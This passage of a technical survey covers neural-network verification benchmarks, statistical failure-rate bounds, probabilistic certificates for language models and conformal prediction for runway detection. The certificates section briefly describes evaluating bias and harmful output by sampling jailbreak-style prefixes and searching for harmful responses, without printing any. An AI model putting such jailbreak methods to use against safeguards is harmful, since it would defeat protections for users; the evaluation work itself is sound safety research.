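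| Images and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

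A digital picture usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Within a distance of 2/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can independently rise or fall by up to two steps. One proof covers all the resulting pictures, up to 5³⁰⁷² (about 10²¹⁴⁷) of them, which a person could hardly tell apart. Even a distance of 8/255 is about 3% of the full range.

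Many ordinary changes fall outside these regions. A slightly longer exposure that raises a bright pixel from 200 to 210 exceeds both distances, and moving the camera by one pixel can change the values along every sharp edge by far more. Certified accuracy at these distances is therefore useful for judging robustness to faint noise or tampering, but almost useless for judging robustness to changes in weather, lighting or viewpoint.

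The columns also show whether the network or the verifier limits certified accuracy. At 8/255 the normal network classifies 57.19% of the pictures correctly. If every run that finished gave a definite answer, about 20% of all pictures are classified correctly but have a misclassified neighbour within that distance. Only 1.34% are unsettled, so a better verifier would barely raise the certified accuracy. At 2/255 the verifier matters more. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but if all its unsettled cases are robust, the true figure is 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the normal network, so the wide network may well be the more robust of the two.

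In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, about 5%, remained unsettled. Even the best network in the table leaves a third of its test pictures without a proof. A picture without a proof is not a failure, so this share can't be compared with a target such as 10⁻⁴ per approach. But a certification argument based only on local robustness would not cover those pictures.

### Which networks are within reach

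The competition's other benchmarks range from small controllers to a classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). The table gives the best result for each of nine of them.

| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Solved | Of these, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 | 6 |
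| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 | 59 |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of a mechanical part | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 | 139 |
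| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Traffic signs | Sign recognition | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 36 of 45 | 0 |

In 2017, some properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks took days to verify, and a few proofs never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN takes only about two seconds for many of them.

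The size of the input region, the type of network and the way it was trained affect the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, the largest network, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are about a hundredth of the size. These networks round their weights, activations or both to plus or minus one, and the verifiers found real counterexamples for most of the instances.

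When a network has only a few inputs, verifiers can cover its whole operating range instead of neighbourhoods of test points. In the cersyve benchmark, each network contains a safety certificate, a function that marks out a set of safe states for a controlled system. The verifier must check, across a bounded state space, that no state in the set breaks the safety constraint and that the controller never moves the system out of the set. Each network also includes the controller and the system's dynamics, so this can be expressed as an ordinary verification problem. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. A proof means that a system that starts in the set stays safe, as long as the model of its dynamics is correct. This is much closer to what a safety engineer needs than local robustness, but the benchmark's systems have at most six state variables.

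Several benchmarks extend this approach to camera images by adding a second network that generates the images. In LinearizeNN, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings, and produces the image that the steering network receives. The verifier treats the pair as one network with four inputs. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. The proofs hold for every image the generator can make, so their value depends on how closely those images match what the real camera records.

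The MetaRoom benchmark deals with camera movement more directly, using images projected from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room. The best tools solved 99 of 100 instances. However, the typical movements are 0.01 millimetres forward or back, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera.

Computer memory sets another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) analysed a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights fill about 4 gigabytes, but calculating linear bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27. Splitting the calculation across two processors halved the memory needed on each. In deeper networks, however, this method has to replace some linear bounds with intervals. On one six-layer network the resulting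 bounds were still sound, but they were off by more than 700 and useless for a proof. Splitting only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. This helps less during branch and bound, when the adjustable slopes of the linear relaxation take up more memory than the weights do.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image, and mixes information between them in a step called attention. The weight that token i gives to token j is

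sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aᵢₖ),  with aᵢⱼ = Qᵢ · Kⱼ / √d,

where Qᵢ and Kⱼ are lists of d numbers calculated from the two tokens. In a plain ReLU network, every multiplication has a fixed weight as one factor. In attention both factors depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. If q lies between −1 and 1, for instance, interval arithmetic puts q × q between −1 and 1 as well, although a square is never negative. The exponentials also rule out a finite list of linear cases.

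The competition's vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. At a distance of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers removed most images with known adversarial inputs, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere and did not enter SoundnessBench.

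*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why it is impractical to prove a property of a language model for every possible text. The number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A sound verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs must, in the worst case, try them all. Proofs about every text in a set become practical only when a rule describes the set compactly, for example as a pattern that a simple automaton can recognise.

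Verifiers usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model, rather than with text. The safeNLP benchmark covers two safety questions: whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, and whether it recognises medical queries. Each relevant sentence is reworded in many ways, a language model converts each version into 30 numbers, and the smallest box containing the results is drawn around them. The verifier must show that a classifier with 128 hidden units puts everything in the box in the right class. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases, and the property was false in 662 of them. The proof does not cover the language model that makes the embeddings, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

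In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They tried to prove that an attention head, one of the parallel attention units in a layer, keeps its largest weight on the same token when the embeddings change slightly. Their method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and their weights are bounded between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits add up to 1, so each weight must equal its lower limit, and the first token leads by 0.2.

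They applied the method to two first-layer heads that earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated words, using 60 sentences with a repeated name. When each embedding value could change by 5 × 10⁻⁴, the proof succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head and on one sentence for the other. At 2 × 10⁻³, it failed on every sentence for both heads. Distances of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the proofs cover small numerical changes to the original sentence's embeddings but no other sentences.

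The results for deeper layers and for the model's predicted next word depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so they are not deterministic guarantees. A search of 450 cases found no counterexamples. A proved version of the error term exists, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate, which would make most bounds too loose to use.

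Researchers often try to explain a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers and then reading the simpler network's active features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) combines the layer and its imitation into a single network that computes their difference, then uses a verifier to bound that difference over a region containing reworded versions of a sentence. For the first layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that every value of one such imitation stays within 1 of the original. Imitations of later layers were worse, and attacks confirmed that the gap was real and not an artefact of loose bounds. Training the imitation with verification in mind cut the proved bound by about 90% in the sixth layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 for all inputs in the region.

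Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they built the region at each layer from the values that reworded sentences produced there, instead of following a set of inputs through the earlier layers. Even a better verifier could not prove robustness that the model lacks, and GPT-2's predicted next word changed in 21% of the cases where they replaced one word with a synonym. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so a deterministic guarantee about what a chatbot writes is a long way off.

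### What the benchmarks leave out

The winning tool's 94% success rate was measured on a particular set of problems. The tools' developers vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Many of the problems have been public for years, so developers can choose settings for each benchmark. The NNV team, for example, states that it tailors its approach to each one. An engineer with a new network starts without settings tuned to it. Tuning doesn't explain all of the tools' success, since NeuralSAT solved 2,637 instances and its developers say it needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning among their aims for future competitions.

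Success rates also depend on the mix of easy and hard instances. SuperSimple, a baseline verifier, searches for counterexamples, calculates linear bounds once or twice and then stops without splitting the problem into smaller ones. It solved 46% of the regular track, including 149 of 150 instances in a malware detection benchmark. By contrast, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every picture that a simple linear bound could handle, so their success rates understate how many ordinary pictures a verifier could certify.

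The way a network is written can also affect how hard it is to verify. ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units. The two leading tools solved all 120 instances of the benchmark that includes these rewritten networks, but PyRAT, which had solved every ACAS Xu instance, solved only 78%. Conversely, an applicant could look for an equivalent network that is easier to verify.

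A more basic restriction is that someone must be able to write the property as conditions on numbers. "The output stays between these limits" and "the class does not change" are easy to write this way. The benchmark for YOLO, an object detector, requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object with enough confidence, so a detector could pass while also reporting objects that aren't there. Until 2026, the competition's specification language could not express a property that compares the same network's outputs on two different inputs, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output", unless the proposers built the comparison into the network. Version 2.0 of the language can express such properties directly.

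The competition measures progress on only the first of three steps that slides from the Topos Institute (2025) describe for a proof about a real system, so even solving every instance would leave the other two open. The first step proves a property of the network on its numerical inputs. The second shows that this property, together with the code that converts physical quantities into network inputs and network outputs into decisions, implies a property that engineers can state in physical terms. The third shows that the physical property produces the desired behaviour in the system's surroundings. For ACAS Xu, the verifier proves a property over five scaled numbers, the second step translates it into a statement about feet and radians, and the third would have to establish that the two aircraft stay apart.

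## Bounds on failure rates from sampled tests

A verifier has to analyse a network's weights, which limits how large the network can be. Engineers can instead run the component on randomly drawn inputs and count the failures. This works for a component of any size, even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. A short calculation then turns the count into a provable upper limit on the failure rate.

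### From a count to a bound

Suppose a component fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in service. If engineers draw n inputs independently, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. They look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For the 10,000 clean head-on encounters discussed earlier, this gives the limit of about 3 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

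The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends this rule to tests with failures. For k failures in n tests, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, and 1 − α is the confidence. Programs usually calculate the limit from the beta distribution, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does for the share of attacks that a filter misses. With 10,000 tests at 95% confidence, the limit is 3.0 per 10,000 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two and 17.0 for ten. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly, so the true confidence is never lower than stated. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding noise to its inputs, also relies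 on it.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a score. The chance that the true average exceeds the sample average by more than e is at most exp(−2ne²). Setting this to 1% gives

e = √(ln 100 / 2n),

or about 1.5 percentage points for n = 10,000. For plain failure counts this is a poor bound. If none of the 10,000 tests fails, Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure rate to 1.5%, while the Clopper–Pearson limit at the same confidence is 0.046%. The gap widens for rare failures. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to plan a test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the sample size. It comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁸, about 500 million times what the zero-failure rule requires.

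According to a draft ISO/IEC standard (2025), methods that estimate the probability of a robustness failure are not sound, whereas formal verification is. The Clopper–Pearson bound is still a theorem, but it bounds the failure rate and does not rule out failures.

### What the tests have to resemble

Both bounds assume that engineers draw the test inputs independently from the same distribution as the inputs in service. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certification company TÜV Austria builds this assumption into its audits by requiring applicants to define the application domain statistically and test on independent samples from it.

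It is easy to collect tests that are not independent. If a network misses the runway in one video frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so 10,000 frames from 50 landings are closer to 50 tests than to 10,000. With 50 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) states its guarantee for independently sampled patients, which avoids treating several decisions about one patient as separate evidence.

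Engineers also weaken a bound if they use the same tests to choose between versions of a component, because the version with the fewest failures may have done well by chance. The clinical study corrects for this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and 95% confidence overall, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures rises from 3/n to 7.6/n.

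A change in the distribution is harder to correct. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Thresholds set on ARC, a collection of science questions, were meant to keep the error rate below 20%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, all five models exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. More ARC questions would not have helped, since a larger sample only makes estimates more precise for the distribution it came from. Conformal prediction, which attaches a set of plausible answers to each output, depends on a similar assumption that the distribution stays the same.

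### The cost of a 10⁻⁹ target

The zero-failure rule also works for hourly rates. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so t failure-free hours give a 95% upper confidence limit on λ of about 3/t. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 34 years, during which nobody could change the software. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

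Two papers made this case against conventional software in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can establish such rates. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. If an observer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees t clean hours, the probability of another s clean hours is

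t / (t + s).

After a year without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is only 50%. Littlewood and Strigini judged that other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar systems, could raise confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

Static neural networks can process inputs much faster than real time, so 3 billion tests at 10,000 inputs per second take three and a half days. But the engineers would also need 3 billion independent inputs, in the proportions found in service, and a way to check each answer. A simulator can produce them, but the bound then holds only for the simulated conditions. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that makes the network fail once in 10 million flight hours. The real failure rate is then at least 100 times the target, however many simulated tests the network passes.

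### Getting by with fewer tests

Littlewood and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with what assessors already believe. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in such detail. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most ε", and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it. For a target p above ε, that distribution puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p. If the prior confidence is θ, then after n clean tests the confidence that the rate meets the target is at least

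θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This can greatly reduce testing when the target is modest. The runway detector described by Durand and colleagues has a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which requires about 30,000 clean approaches under the zero-failure rule. Assessors who start 90% sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ reach 95% confidence after about 8,300. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same calculation with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ still requires 830 million hours. With only a million clean hours, assessors would have to start above 94.99% to finish at 95%. Nearly all the confidence would come from the prior, and it is hard to see what could justify such a prior for a network trained from examples.

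Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution q that favours cases where failures are likely, and weights each failure by f(x)/q(x), where f is the distribution in service. The weighted average estimates the true failure rate. Levy and Katz (2021) object in *RoMA* that a few samples with large weights can make the estimate very inaccurate.

When no test fails, the zero-failure rule limits the failure rate under q to 3/n, but the rate in service could be as high as that limit times the largest weight. The largest weight is at least 1, because f and q both sum to 1 over all inputs. Importance sampling therefore can't improve on 3/n unless other evidence rules out failures on the inputs with large weights. Suppose engineers could prove that a network fails only in strong glare, which occurs in one approach in a thousand. Then 30,000 clean tests in glare would limit the overall failure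 rate to 10⁻⁷. The proof makes this limit a thousand times tighter than the tests alone could, so proofs and sampled tests work well together.

Redundancy allows each component a higher failure rate. If a system fails only when two components fail in the same hour, hourly failure rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ give a joint rate of 10⁻⁹, provided that the failures are independent. Engineers could then test the components for 30,000 and 300,000 hours respectively. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is an unproven claim, and pointed to experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two networks trained on similar images may well have the same weakness. If the second component fails in 1% of the hours in which the first does, the joint rate is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the target of 10⁻⁹.

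Testing for independence takes as long as the original test. To show that the second component fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the hours when the first fails, engineers would have to observe 300,000 failures of the first, which takes 3 billion hours. Components that work on different principles, such as a camera network and satellite navigation, share fewer causes of failure. The case for combining them depends on engineering knowledge of those causes, since tests can't confirm the joint rate.

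### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Katz designed RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) to estimate, from about a thousand samples, how likely a random change to a given image is to cause a confident misclassification. They considered plain counting impractical because such failures are usually very rare. RoMA instead measures how close each sample comes to failing.

RoMA draws random images within a distance ε of the original and runs the network on each. It records the highest confidence score that any wrong class receives, and counts a score above a threshold, such as 0.6, as a failure. An Anderson–Darling test then checks whether the recorded scores follow a normal distribution. If they do, RoMA uses their mean and standard deviation to calculate the share of the distribution above the threshold. In one example, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the threshold of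 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and RoMA gave a robustness of 95.91%.

Most images do not produce normal scores. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, only 1,282 of 10,000 test images did. RoMA then applies the Box–Cox transformation,

(x^λ − 1)/λ, or ln x if λ = 0,

with λ chosen to make the scores as close to normal as possible, and repeats the test. If the scores fail again, the program stops without an answer. In an experiment with ε = 0.04, it gave an answer for 90.48% of the images. The average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, so an overall figure would have hidden a large difference between categories.

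Passing the normality test means only that the sample revealed no clear departure from a normal distribution, so Levy and Katz overstate the result when they write that the test guarantees the soundness of these scores. A thousand samples seldom reach beyond 3.5 standard deviations, while a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations from the mean, so the sample cannot confirm that the curve holds that far out. Suppose one perturbed image in 100,000 triggers a separate fault that produces a confident wrong answer. A run of 1,000 samples has a 99% chance of missing the fault, in which case the fitted curve will not include it. RoMA's result also has no confidence level, so it is an estimate and not a formal guarantee.

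*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) checks RoMA's accuracy against Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into safe and unsafe parts and adds up their volumes. Exact Count finished only on very small networks. On six synthetic networks, RoMA's results were within one percentage point of the exact ones, though they overstated robustness in four cases. The networks violated the property on 11% to 95% of their inputs, so the comparison did not test rare failures.

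The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units each, were too large for Exact Count, which timed out after 24 hours on all five tested. RoMA took less than 16 minutes on each and estimated their robustness at between 97.21% and 99.18%, but there were no exact figures to check these estimates against. The original results therefore do not support Levy and Perl's description of the ACAS Xu networks as an example where exact counting is feasible and RoMA deviates by less than 1%.

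Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on text classifiers with 110 million parameters. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normal for 75% to 82% of the sentences. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after transformation. RoMA's average for one classifier was still 94.44%, close to the 94.61% the team found by trying every possible typo. This is encouraging for RoMA's use as an estimate, but the formal argument no longer applied. When scores fail the test, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every case or narrowing the set of perturbations until the scores become normal, which leaves the excluded perturbations without a certificate.

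gRoMA extends the method from single images to whole categories. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, took 100 images per category, ran RoMA on those that the network classified correctly, and averaged the results. The category scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that an average was off by more than 5 percentage points, and reported a chance below 0.16% even for the worst category.

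That figure depends on a second use of the normal distribution. Hoeffding's inequality needs a fixed range for the scores, and a robustness score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With that range and 100 images, the inequality shows only that the chance of overstating the average by 5 points is at most 61%, which is useless. The team instead set the range to five standard deviations on either side of the average, calculated from the scores. Otherwise, they would have needed about 1,300 images per category. Even if the reported bound is correct, a score of 99.52% with a 5-point margin allows a failure rate of more than 5%. The images must also represent the category, and for aeroplanes the team mainly used the Airbus A320-200.

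Both tools deal with random changes, such as scratches on a lens, and Levy and Katz explicitly exclude attackers. An attacker can have a much larger effect. For example, a unit might add up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights. If each value changes independently and at random by up to ε, most of the changes cancel, and the change in the sum has a standard deviation of 32ε. An attacker who raises every value by ε changes the sum by 3,072ε, or 96 standard deviations. A network can thus withstand practically every random perturbation within a region and still fail against an attack in the same region. Even for accidents, the result depends on choosing a realistic distribution, because a scratch alters neighbouring pixels together.

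### Certificates for language models

Language models are too large for today's verifiers, but sampling needs only their outputs. Several teams have therefore defined a distribution of prompts, drawn samples from it and calculated Clopper–Pearson bounds. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) introduced LLMCert-C, originally QuaCer-C. Its successors include LLMCert-B, from *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and C³LLM, from *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025). *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies the approach to models that choose software tools, and *Lumos* (2025) provides a language for writing such certificates. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the prompt fixed.

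| Certificate | Behaviour | What varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| LLMCert-C | Answering a question correctly from supplied text | Questions built from a knowledge graph, with shuffled and distracting passages |
| LLMCert-B | Responding without bias towards demographic groups | Prefixes added to given prompts: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or altered jailbreaks |
| C³LLM | Giving a catastrophic response during a conversation | Sequences of queries from a graph that links similar queries |
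| LLMCert-T | Selecting a suitable tool | Trials drawn from a declared distribution |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Producing harmful output | Only the model's output, for one fixed prompt |

A knowledge graph is a network of facts, such as which drug treats which disease. LLMCert-C picks a random path through the graph, turns it into a question and adds the texts needed to answer it. Chaudhary and colleagues drew 250 questions for each certificate and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a correct answer. On medical questions, GPT-4o's interval averaged 0.97 to 1.00, but adding distracting passages lowered it to 0.85 to 0.95. The model had scored 0.99 on a fixed set of questions without distracting passages, so the choice of distribution affected the result far more than sampling error did.

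These sample sizes are far too small for high assurance. If a model answers all 250 questions correctly, the two-sided 95% interval still allows a failure rate of about 1.5%. Larger samples are easy to draw, but the certificate would still apply only to prompts built in the same way, from random walks through a knowledge graph, and real users' questions don't follow that distribution. Attackers are a bigger problem, since they look for prompts that the distribution makes rare or leaves out.

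The certificates are more useful for exposing dangerous models, because a high failure rate on any realistic distribution is cause for concern. Wang and colleagues found a lower bound of 70% on the probability of a catastrophic response for the worst model under one of their conversation distributions.

When harmful outputs are rare, a sample often contains none, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is then zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead search the tree of possible responses, where each branch adds a token with a probability given by the model. A heuristic guides the search towards harmful text, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. If the classifier or person labelling the responses does so correctly, this total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful response, so it is a certain lower bound however poor the heuristic. A harmless response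 labelled as harmful would inflate the total. A high total can establish that a prompt is dangerous, but a low one may just mean that the search missed harmful responses.

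## Coverage and generalisation bounds for future data

A bound on a component's overall failure rate gives little help with any single output. A control program that receives a position estimate may need to account for how far off that estimate could be. Conformal prediction addresses this by turning each output into a range of values, or a list of classes, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Generalisation bounds instead concern how much worse a network will do on new data than on its training data.

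### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway. Engineers set aside a calibration set of n labelled cases not used in training, and then take four steps.

1. They run the network on each calibration case and calculate a score sᵢ that grows with the error. For a distance, the score can be |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|, the difference between the true and estimated values. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
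2. They choose a permitted miss rate α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. They sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, the program outputs every answer whose score would be at most q. For a distance, this is the interval ŷ ± q. For a classifier, it is every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.01, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error is 12 metres, the program reports each estimate as plus or minus 12 metres, and the interval contains the true distance with at least 99% probability.

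The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases (the calibration cases and the new one) is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), or more if there are ties. In that case it is no larger than q, and the output contains the truth. Since k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α, the guarantee follows. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same result to decide when a flight-test monitor should raise an alert, given a miss rate that the user chooses.

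Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but video frames from the same few landings usually aren't.

The argument makes no assumption about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a very bad one. A program that ignores its input and lists every class 99% of the time, and none otherwise, also has 99% coverage. The network's quality affects only the size of the prediction sets. A collision-avoidance system that always returned all five advisories would always include the right one but would be useless, so a coverage figure means little without the typical set size.

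### One calibration set

The 99% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. An engineer calibrates a component once, and its actual coverage may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For 999 calibration cases and k = 990, the mean is 99% and the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 99%, and about 7% give one below 98.5%.

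A larger threshold fixes this. Taking the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th gives at least 95% confidence that the coverage of this particular component is 99% or more. The calculation is the binomial one behind the Clopper–Pearson bound, with four misses in 999 tests. It gives a certification argument the bound it needs on the miss rate, with a stated confidence, but the larger threshold makes the interval wider.

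Small calibration sets are a bigger problem. With 99 cases, the threshold for 99% coverage is the largest score, and one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 97%. With fewer than 99, k exceeds n, and the only valid output is the set of all possible answers. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that the usual guarantee loses relevance in such cases and proposes a replacement. In general, a miss rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases, so a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ would need about a billion. Conformal prediction is therefore limited by the amount of data it needs, as sampled tests are.

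### Runway detection

A vision-based landing system finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to a box around it, locates the runway's corners in the crop and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The position becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners, so the box has to contain the whole runway. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes of two common detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6.

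The original detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on average precision, which usually counts a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough. When a detection also had to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3, because the predicted boxes nearly always cut off part of it.

Each side of a box has its own error, so the team calculated a separate threshold for each of the four sides. They aimed for 70% coverage (α = 0.3) and allowed each side a miss rate of α/4, or 7.5%. The chance of a miss on at least one side is then at most 30%, however the four errors are related. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to box size.

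| Detector | Margin | Measured coverage | Average margin per side | Average growth in width and height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 16% |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 11% |

All four versions exceeded the target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute the excess to the division by four, which is cautious when one box misses on several sides at once. The stricter precision score rose to between 52.7 and 56.9, while the ordinary one stayed above 92.

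The experiment shows that the method works, but up to 30% of the boxes may still cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing system. For 99% coverage, the permitted miss rate on each side would be 0.25%, requiring at least 399 calibration images and thresholds close to the largest errors among them. The 10⁻⁴ target of the runway detector described by Durand and colleagues would require about 40,000 independent images. The guarantee also covers only runways that the detector has found, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge. It depends on calibration images that match the conditions of use, as Zouzou and colleagues say.

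### Rare cases

Coverage is also an average over inputs. If 1% of approaches take place in fog, a component with 99% coverage could miss every time in fog and never otherwise. Engineers can address this for a known group by calibrating on it separately, but each group then needs its own calibration cases, at least 99 for 99% coverage. Rare, dangerous conditions have the least data. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* gives an example from aircraft design, where engineers predicting stress-related failures want to know the error in each part of the aircraft, not just the average.

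A guarantee of 99% coverage at every individual input would be better still. For continuous inputs, no method can provide this from a finite sample without further assumptions, unless its prediction sets are so large that they are almost useless.

### Risk control

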